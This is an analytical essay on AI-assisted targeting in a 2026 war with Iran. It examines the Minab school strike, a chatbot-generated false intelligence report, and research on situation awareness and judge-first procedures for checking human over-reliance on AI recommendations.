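The United States and Israel began their air war against Iran on February 28, 2026. The main American targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, powered in part by Anthropic's language model Claude. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven in a public talk two weeks into the war. He said it merged radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture, found the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated plans of attack. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that it also suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would "always make final decisions".

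Several accounts use the figure 1,000, but for different things. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that the US struck 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000. Shoker and Dorsey write that the systems generated about 1,000 a day, and Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) attributes to CENTCOM a claim of 1,000 an hour. Shoker and Dorsey also report more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At 1,000 an hour, the software would have generated 13,000 targets in 13 hours, so the hourly figure can at most describe how many targets the software could generate, not how many targets people reviewed and attacked.

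People could also make some of the first day's decisions in advance. American planners had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and one person familiar with the planning told the Post that they added hundreds more in the last weeks before the war. Most of the time for review therefore came before the first missile was fired.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

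The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. CNN reporting carried by KEYT says that an independent investigation reached CENTCOM in April, and Cooper told Congress in May that the full inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 23, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported. The claims about the strike therefore have very different standing:

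| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| 157 people died, with grounds to believe the strike was a war crime | Official finding, by a United Nations mission |
| The US military hit the school | Anonymous reports of a preliminary Pentagon finding; in named testimony, Cooper said only that the event "correlated" with a US attack |
| The target data were out of date | Anonymous reports of the same preliminary finding |
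| An analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed | Press report, with no official confirmation |
| The targeting platform carried warnings to recheck old data, and people ignored them | Anonymous report, from three sources |
| Maven recommended the site | Press report, with no official confirmation |
| A person made the final decision | Named opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, in line with Cooper's general statement |

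The New York Times (2026) first reported the preliminary finding. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* also cites two anonymous sources who said CENTCOM had created the coordinates from old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database.

The school had once been part of the base. The Post's analysis of satellite images shows a wall between the two from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, the analyst recorded the change in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the entry.

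More time with the target entry would not have shown the approver the analyst's note. Former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) say that reviewers normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. An internet search, however, would have turned up the school.

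Two details make the error look easier to find. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the walls and the play area, which would make the database label older than the image. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, in The New Arab, relays what three anonymous sources told CNN: the platform displayed alerts to verify the old intelligence again, and people passed over them for "expediency". If that is true, the screen showed that the entry needed checking, even though it did not show a school. A few minutes with a current map might have been enough, and no incoming missile imposed the deadline.

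Accounts of the software's role conflict. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list and think AI would probably have noticed the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes later Bloomberg reporting, in which officials involved in the unreleased review listed old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts could be right if analysts let the entry go stale and the software then passed it along quickly, in a format that looked current. It is also unclear whether CENTCOM carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign.

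CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It draws on more public information, and staff must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official database. The new flags address the missing evidence, but if people did ignore the earlier alerts, more alerts will help only if someone has to answer them before the strike proceeds.

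### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September, CNN reported that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the same war because of a false intelligence report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). All four of CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed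 personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

Someone reading only the finished report could not easily have found the mistake, because the familiar format hid how the analyst reached the conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data come from. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst if the manifest data contradicted the chatbot, which the published accounts do not make clear, but it does not fit the officials who went back to the evidence.

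This is a rare public example of people refusing in time, perhaps because of the stakes. Boarding a Chinese ship in wartime is unusual enough that people are likely to check the decision again, whereas the building in Minab was one of about 1,000 targets and had been on file as a naval facility for years.

### How much review can a staff provide?

The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets. For 1,000 targets:

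| Time per target | Person-hours | Full-time reviewers, if they have one 8-hour day | Full-time reviewers, if they have 30 such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1, for less than a day |
| 5 minutes | 83 | about 10 | 1, for about ten days |
| 30 minutes | 500 | about 63 | about 2 |

Spending half an hour reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 63 people if they had started that morning, or about two if they had started a month earlier. At the war's average of 340 targets a day, it would take about 21 reviewers. Those are small numbers for a military that can hit 1,000 targets in a day, though qualified people may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first big AI targeting project, told the Los Angeles Times that by 2017 he could barely fill such jobs. Adding reviewers also doesn't give more time to the commander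 who signs at the end. One person who approves 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day has an average of 43 seconds for each.

An average review time can hide sensible differences in how long staff spend on each target. With 100 person-hours for 1,000 targets, a staff could give every target six minutes, or give 191 targets half an hour and the other 809 just 20 seconds. The second plan is better if the staff can tell which entries are doubtful. Minab might well have been given 20 seconds, since a long-standing entry for a naval base looks reliable.

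These calculations show how much scrutiny is possible at most, not how good it is. Approvers can't read a file in twenty seconds, and even with half an hour they may not read the right one. Several reviews of the building in Minab, for example, left its entry unchanged.

Software could raise this limit by making each check faster. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report in which an AI assistant cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise, which would shorten a 30-minute check to 54 seconds. They note that nobody has independently verified the figure and that faster checks are not necessarily more accurate. According to the same report, the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

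## Can tests show that an approver understood the situation?

An inspector can time a review but has to infer whether the approver understood the target. Researchers usually study this by measuring situation awareness, which means whether a person perceives the important facts, understands them and can predict what will happen next. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found 38 tools for this in 14 reviews that together covered at least 477 studies. Some tools test what a person knows. Others record the person's own opinion of their awareness, an observer's opinion of it, or signs such as eye movements.

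### Questions during a frozen simulation

The most widely used test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulated mission at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions about the situation from memory, the experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, and the mission resumes.

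The questions have to fit the job. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, advise researchers to interview specialists about an operator's goals, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. Suppose an air-defense battery is in automatic mode, and its software has just classified track 07 as a missile. The track is descending, has not answered the radio query and is flying too slowly for that type of missile. The experimenter freezes the simulation and asks:

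| Level | Question for the approver | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is track 07 climbing, level or descending? | Descending |
| Perception | Which operating mode is the battery in? | Automatic |
| Comprehension | Does the missing reply show that track 07 is hostile? | No, a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed |
| Comprehension | Which fact fits the software's classification least well? | The speed |
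| Projection | What will the system do if nobody acts? | Fire |
| Projection | What should track 07 do next if it is a friendly jet coming in to land? | Slow down and turn toward the runway |

The operators on USS Vincennes who reported that the aircraft was diving would have given the wrong answer to a question like the first one. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 would probably have given the wrong answer to the question about the operating mode.

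The experimenter also has to decide what counts as correct. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have answered perfectly if asked how the display classified the track, and wrongly if asked what the object was. Unlike the first question, the second tests whether the display is right as well as whether people read it correctly, so a wrong answer may be the equipment's fault.

Moens and colleagues pass on rules that experimenters should wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, leave three to six minutes between freezes, and ask about 10 to 15 questions in no more than two minutes. They also should not add up scores from different levels. A Patriot engagement lasts only 50 to 100 seconds, so an experimenter can stop each one at most once and needs many engagements to test one officer.

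Headquarters work is easier to interrupt. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on staff members' screens twice a day. The researchers set the times in advance, although the rules call for random times, so staff who worked out the schedule could have prepared.

The main objection to freezing is that it tests memory. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) cites a driving experiment in which people forgot where other cars were during the 14 seconds they took to answer. It also cites a planning experiment in which SAGAT scores fell as teams got better communication tools, apparently because people relied on the screen instead of memorizing facts. Similarly, an officer who can check an altitude at a glance has little reason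 to remember it.

### Questions while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays on during questioning, so operators don't have to answer from memory. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and then answers it. A question might be "Which of these two aircraft is higher?" A long delay before accepting suggests a heavy workload. A quick, correct answer suggests good awareness, whether the operator remembered the fact or knew where to look.

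But operators can postpone the question until things are quiet, so SPAM may miss the busy moments when awareness is most likely to fail. A question can also draw attention to what it asks about. An officer asked about track 07's speed will look at the speed, and may then catch an error they would have missed outside the experiment.

SPAM interferes with the work more often than SAGAT, according to Moens and colleagues. SPAM worsened performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. SAGAT's freezes may still interfere, because small studies can easily miss a modest effect, and de Winter and colleagues cite another experiment in which freezes worsened performance.

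### Do better scores mean better decisions?

SAGAT looks like a very good test in Endsley (2021), *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. It detected a difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies where researchers expected one, for instance between two display designs, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of studies. The two tests predicted performance about equally well. Moens and colleagues call SAGAT the current gold standard, but they note that the favorable evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews. That concern is partly offset because those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

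The claim about predicting performance has a serious flaw. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticized the online version of the analysis before it appeared in print. Endsley had given a study the full score for prediction if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, and had averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations. A typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, such a study has a 79% chance of at least one significant result, compared with 41% if it reports only one correlation.

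Averaging only the statistically significant correlations between situation awareness and performance gave 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the average fell to 0.29. A broader meta-analysis by Bakdash and other colleagues (2021) pooled 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. The plausible range for individual correlations ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some tasks people with better awareness may perform no better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, which pooled 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

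If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone with above-average awareness has about a 58% chance of performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The correlation may be weak partly because the tests measure awareness poorly, which would lower it even if awareness matters a great deal to performance. Moens and colleagues report one study of nursing students in which the internal consistency of SAGAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is the maximum and researchers often want at least 0.7. If the awareness scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the performance scores 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.26 implies a true one of 0.26 / √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.44. This gives some support to the theory that awareness matters to performance, but it does not make the scores more useful for judging an individual officer.

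In Endsley's theory, awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. An officer may understand the situation perfectly and have no time to act, while another may make the right choice by luck.

Military studies give similarly mixed results. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared a freeze test, self-ratings and interviews in a military planning task. No two measures correlated with each other, and only the freeze test correlated with performance. That correlation was 0.66, but with 20 participants its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. In a missile-control experiment with 42 participants, cited by de Winter and colleagues, SAGAT scores had no significant correlation with performance. This is weak evidence against a true correlation of 0.26, because a study of that size would miss it more than half the time.

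A single correlation can also miss a curved relationship. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (2021), Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues found that performance followed a curve as team awareness changed.

### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, operators rate themselves after the mission. They score ten features of the experience from 1 to 7, including the complexity of the situation and their own spare mental capacity. These cover the demand on attention, the supply of attention and understanding. The overall score is

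understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose two officers both rate their understanding at 5 and their supply of attention at 4. One rates the demand on it at 2 and scores 5 − (2 − 4) = 7. The other rates the demand at 6 and scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. They report the same understanding, but the one who found the work harder scores much lower.

This probably explains a result that Salmon and colleagues summarize from a simulator of a North American air-defense center. SAGAT scores correlated with performance on questions that experimenters asked during the task, while SART scores were related to scores on a workload questionnaire. In a separate study of fighter pilots, SAGAT and SART scores did not correlate.

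People often don't know what they have missed, and a better formula would not solve this deeper problem. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people who rated themselves highly on SART were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Ratings also depend on how the mission turned out, because people who succeed tend to conclude that they understood what was going on. The air-warfare adviser on Vincennes, who had "no reason to doubt" the reports of a descent, would presumably have rated his own awareness highly just before the launch.

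Even so, Green and colleagues report that US operational tests, the final trials before a system enters service, measure awareness mostly with surveys. They call these methods inadequate for current systems. A military service that relies on surveys may learn that approvers feel well informed, but not whether they are.

Confidence is still worth recording alongside factual answers, because an approver who is wrong but confident will probably not refuse or ask for help, as an unsure approver can.

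### Watching behavior and eyes

Observers can rate operators instead. In a method for platoon leaders, specialists score 28 behaviors that they associate with good awareness. Their ratings agreed with SAGAT scores in a study of 14 people from the infantry. But observers see only what someone does, so they can't tell how much a silent officer has noticed.

Eye-trackers record where people look continuously and without interrupting them. De Winter and colleagues had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and participants wrote down the state of the dials. People who looked at more of the dials during crossings tended to detect more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78. Their written answers were poor and only weakly related to their performance.

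De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements are the better measure. But their task favors that result, because a person can hardly detect a crossing on a dial without looking at it. They object similarly to some studies that support SAGAT, in which the questions closely resembled the task they were supposed to predict. Approving a target takes more than noticing a pointer. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some students looked at the contrary readings without taking them in, and an eye-tracker would have counted those students as attentive.

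### Is the concept circular?

Some researchers object to the concept of situation awareness. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that human factors research relies too much on commonsense labels. They argue that these labels replace one vague term with another, cannot be proven wrong, and are applied to situations they were never meant to explain. Their main example was complacency, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, explain that the criticism also applies to situation awareness. An investigator can attribute a crew's error to a loss of awareness, then cite the same error as proof that the crew had lost awareness.

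Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, adds that the label "loss of situation awareness" can harm people. After an American jet killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007, a coroner found that its crew had lost situational awareness and were looking at the wrong village. In another case, prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Dekker argues that the label means only that investigators now know more than the operator knew then, a gap anyone can find after an accident.

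Endsley replied in the same journal issue. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary, she defended situation awareness as a valid and distinct concept that helps designers improve systems, and denied that using it means blaming the operator. In a separate article that year, Endsley argued that the criticisms of the three-level model are based on misunderstandings.

The charge of circularity is convincing for many accident reports but not for a well-run freeze test. The experimenter scores the operator's answers without knowing how the mission will end, and an operator can score badly and still succeed. The theory could therefore be proved wrong, and the weak correlations between scores and performance give it only modest support. Accident investigators have no such independent score. Their statement that the captain of USS Gettysburg had low situation awareness explained little. Their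 more specific findings, that people on the cruiser thought all the jets had landed and did not know the identification system was down, explain a good deal and suggest remedies.

Others think researchers should look for awareness across the whole system rather than in one person's head. Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, argue that systems lose situation awareness, not people. This fits Gettysburg, where people aboard the carrier must have known that jets were still in the air. Testing only the captain would have shown that he lacked this fact, but not that someone else in the strike group had it. But few tools measure a whole system's awareness, and anyone who wants to hold the captain responsible still has to ask what he knew.

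### From a score to one engagement

If an officer answers eight of ten questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of what the officer might need to know, the exact 95% confidence interval for the officer's true rate of correct answers runs from roughly 44% to 97%. Even a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the answers as independent. An officer who confuses two tracks may get four answers wrong for that one reason. Guessing can also raise the score. If every question has two possible answers, an officer who knows six and guesses the other four will average eight correct. The total also does not show which questions the officer got wrong. They could be about a distant, unimportant track or about the two facts showing that the target is friendly.

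More questions would make the estimate more precise. If an officer gets 80 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87%. But the score still measures average performance in a simulation, where the officer knows that nobody will die. It can't show what the officer knew during one real engagement, perhaps after a sleepless night and with a broken data link.

In the dial experiment, looking at the dials predicted detection of crossings much better across whole sessions (a correlation of 0.78) than for individual crossings (0.31). So neither a high score nor a low one is good proof of whether an approver understood a particular target.

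Test scores are more useful for judging equipment and training. If 30 of 40 trained officers cannot tell which mode the battery is in, the cause is more likely to be the display or the training than carelessness.

### Better evidence of understanding

Most awareness questions are about the situation, but an approver also needs to understand why the software made its proposal. To test this, experimenters might ask the officer with the warehouse on the screen whether the software would still rank the building highly without the drone video, then remove the video, run the software again and check the answer. This question is harder to bluff through than a request to explain the recommendation, which an officer could answer by repeating the text on the screen. But an officer could predict the software's output correctly without knowing whether the building holds ammunition.

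Experimenters can test whether an officer refuses wrong recommendations by planting some among sound ones. For them to conclude with 95% confidence that one officer catches at least 80% of such errors, the officer would have to catch 14 out of 14. If 2% of proposals are wrong, the test would need about 700 proposals. Experimenters can plant only the errors they think of, which may be easier to spot than the software's real ones. A test on a live system would also need a reliable way to stop the approval of a planted target from firing the weapon.

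The most informative design combines planted errors with questions to the participants. In the life-support experiment, the students' answers distinguished those who had not checked the evidence from those who had checked it without taking it in. Researchers could not have found this difference by only counting accepted errors.

None of this can be done after a real attack, but records of what the approver opened may survive. Green and colleagues note that many systems can already record such actions without disturbing the operator. These records are better evidence that an approver didn't know something than that they did. If the officer never opened the report that the warehouse stored grain, and nobody mentioned it, they approved the attack without knowing what it said.

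Green and colleagues also suggest using reports that soldiers already make. Commanders issue lists of essential questions about the enemy and the surroundings, and testers could compare the soldiers' answers with the truth. Nobody has validated this as a measure of awareness. The equivalent for an approver would be to state briefly, before each attack, what the building is, who is inside and how the approver knows. The statement would be free of hindsight, but an approver who had just read the software's summary might just repeat that summary.

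## Does judging before seeing the machine's recommendation help?

One way to keep an approver from merely repeating the software's summary is to ask for a judgment before showing the recommendation. In a judge-first procedure, the officer with the warehouse on the screen would take five steps:

1. *Look at the evidence.* The officer sees the drone video, the intercepted calls and the reports, but not the software's label, ranking or suggested weapon.
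2. *Record a judgment.* The officer enters an identification and a level of confidence, for instance "grain store, 60%". The system saves the entry so that nobody can alter it later.
3. *See the recommendation.* The software's answer appears: an ammunition store, high on the list.
4. *Explain any disagreement.* The officer writes down which piece of evidence accounts for the difference.
5. *Decide.* The officer approves the entry, rejects it or sends it back for more work.

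Psychologists study advice-taking with nearly the same sequence, called a judge-advisor system. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, participants answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's advice and then confirmed or changed their answer. The written explanation is an extra step whose effect the experiments below did not measure separately.

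### Why it could help, and how it could fail

Judging first is mainly meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. An officer who has already read the software's answer, "ammunition store", sees trucks at night as ammunition deliveries. If the officer has written "grain store" before seeing that answer, they have their own judgment to compare with it.

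Judging first also keeps the officer's evidence separate from the machine's. A person and a machine do best together when their errors are unrelated, and an officer who starts from the machine's answer is likely to copy some of its errors.

The procedure could fail because people defend an answer once they have given it, even against good advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, contrasts this commitment effect with the protective effect of judging first. Officers could also start giving perfunctory first answers, entering "unknown, 50%" and waiting because they know the software's answer is coming. In some cases, they may not have time to give a first answer.

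Hiding the recommendation is also difficult, because the officer knows that the software picked each building on the target list out of thousands. To conceal which buildings it picked, staff would have to mix in others that it had not flagged. Adding one unflagged building for every flagged one would double the officer's work.

### What happened when researchers changed the order

Three earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 online participants pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI got one meal in four wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to interrupt quick acceptance. They had to answer first, click a button to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The published results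 pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the results do not isolate the effect of judging first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight of them judged each image before seeing the AI's flags, and 11 saw the flags from the start. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave members of the public mock criminal cases in which the witness statements pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI contradicted the statements in a third of the cases. The first experiment had 150 participants and the second 260.

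In a 2026 experiment, Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge first, to see the AI's recommendation first or to work without AI. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in classroom scenarios, and half the recommendations were deliberately misleading. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the task closest to target identification. In its final experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with software that was right 92.5% of the time. When participants judged first, they saw the software's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

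The table gives the share of final answers that were correct, except in the rows for Agudo and colleagues. Those rows use the answers people chose while the AI's assessment was on the screen, and the group that saw the advice first gave its final verdict later. Some figures for the meal and face experiments are calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | Machine wrong, person judged first | Machine wrong, advice shown first | Machine right, person judged first | Machine right, advice shown first |
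|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, three designs pooled | 27% | 8% | about 67% | about 72% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, clearest findings | 66% | 62% | 94% | 96% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 43% | 34% | not reported | not reported |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment (all three cases right) | 31% | 30% | not reported | not reported |
| Yan | 54% | 37% | 65% | 66% |
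| Kokje and colleagues | 62% | 72% | 96% | 94% |

Yan's experiment is the best evidence in favor because it randomized the order and included both good and bad advice. Trainees who judged first copied a misleading recommendation completely 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the recommendation first. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as those who had no AI, so judging first largely removed the harm. But half the recommendations were wrong, which is far more than an army would accept, and a panel of seven experts decided which answers counted as right.

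The criminal cases show that the benefit of judging first can disappear once people see the AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment judged the case correctly, against 37% of those who had. After the first group saw it too, only 43% gave a correct final verdict, against 34% in the other group while the assessment was on the screen, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people in the first group, 32 ended up undecided, choosing a medium probability of guilt, and only ten ended up with the AI's verdict. An undecided officer can ask for more work on the warehouse, but indecision during a missile attack may be as bad as a wrong answer.

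Even when the final decision gets worse, a headquarters could use the saved first answer to find cases where an officer noticed a problem and then deferred to the machine.

### The cost in good advice

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about one in 20 of those on which they and the AI disagreed. This hurt their accuracy, because the AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%. Their final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

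Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's flags also found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw the flags from the start. When they had spotted something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other group. Another look would be most valuable to an approver who disagrees with the software. The study had only 19 participants, so its estimates of these differences are imprecise.

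Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, whether or not they judged first, although individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The order also mattered little for findings that needed immediate treatment, where both groups agreed with about two-thirds of the AI's flags. On less urgent findings, radiologists who saw the flags first agreed with 76% of them, compared with 65% for those who judged first. If people anchor less when the stakes are high, judging first may help less with lethal decisions than the other experiments suggest. But the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

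Sticking to a first answer is sensible when the person has good reason to be confident. In a small analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. But confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. The confidence of Yan's trainees averaged 77 out of 100 when they were right and still about 64 when they were wrong.

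People who judge first don't always resist the machine's recommendation. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that five specialists who made a diagnosis before consulting the AI then agreed with it more than six doctors who used it throughout. This is weak evidence about the effect of judging first, because the groups were tiny and three of the six doctors were trainees. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarizes wider research in which people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgment, though in one exception clinicians moved toward an algorithm despite strong disagreement.

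Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong. In Yan's experiment, it raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by about one point when the advice was good. If those figures held elsewhere, judging first would produce more correct answers overall whenever more than about 6% of recommendations were wrong. At an error rate of 2%, it would still be worthwhile if approving a wrong attack were more than three times as bad as refusing a sound one. The one-point loss is very uncertain, though, with a confidence interval running from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about three.

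### Errors that the person and the machine share

Face matching is the one experiment in the table where judging first did worse against wrong advice. The reason becomes clear when the results are scaled to 1,000 pairs of photographs:

| What happened | Software wrong (75 pairs) | Software right (925 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the software's, so no advice appeared | 19 | 827 |
| First answer differed, and the person kept it | 47 | 40 |
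| First answer differed, and the person switched | 9 | 58 |

People who disagreed with the software when it was wrong usually kept their own answers. But in 19 of the 75 cases they had made the same mistake as the software, so no warning appeared and the error went through. Some faces were hard for both people and the software, so their mistakes were not independent. People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs the software got wrong, but on only 11% of the pairs it got right.

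Disagreement was still informative, because the software was wrong in 7.5% of all pairs but in more than a third of the 154 disagreements. A headquarters short of time could therefore concentrate its checks on the disagreements, as long as it did not treat agreement as proof that the answer was right. The most dangerous outcome is for the approver and the software to agree on a wrong target, because nothing then prompts anyone to look again.

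### Other ways to make people check

Giving advice only on request, which resembles judging first, did not change overall accuracy when Kokje and colleagues tested it with 80 people. Participants asked for the software's answer on 27% of pairs. They followed advice more readily when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. An approver may therefore request a recommendation when least able to judge whether it is right.

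Showing uncertainty has had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of housing estimates in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference. Similarity scores for the two faces did not improve accuracy in Kokje and colleagues' study either. People tended to request a score when they already doubted the software, and then rejected more of its correct answers.

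*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier than solving the problem alone. *First Impressions* mentions a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

Forcing people to think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that in the meal task, people who enjoy such thinking gained more from forcing than those who do not, but liked the designs less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing lowered reliance on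 both correct and wrong advice, and treats forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes. This fits the view that automation bias is a way of saving effort.

#### Proposals without such tests

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two designs that would challenge the recommendation. The first is a reflection machine, which asks questions instead of giving answers. It might ask the officer what else could bring trucks to a warehouse at night, or which facts about the neighborhood are missing. The second is a defeater, a built-in signal that gives a reason for doubt. An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the recommendation ("this video is four months old"), while a rebutting defeater offers evidence against its conclusion ("a report in this file describes a grain store"). Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias.

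*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that existing forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision. It proposes instead building decision support around the hypotheses a person is considering.

These arguments for designs don't measure how many errors approvers would catch. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that reflection machines need at least some spare time, that people may answer the questions as a formality, and that too many defeaters could overload an officer or teach them to ignore the signals. The reported warnings about old data before the Minab strike were effectively undercutting defeaters. If anonymous sources are right that people passed over them, the worry about ignored signals is justified. A rebutting defeater also requires software that can find the contrary evidence, and at Minab the software could not have found the analyst's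 note if it was in an unconnected tool.

Jovchevski and colleagues raise another problem with the fourth step of the judge-first procedure. If only people who reject a recommendation have to justify themselves at length, approving becomes easier than disagreeing. Fogliato and colleagues suggest such written justifications for radiologists who contradict a confident AI on a critical finding. For weapon approvers, requiring an explanation of the same length whether they approve or refuse would be safer, though this too needs testing.

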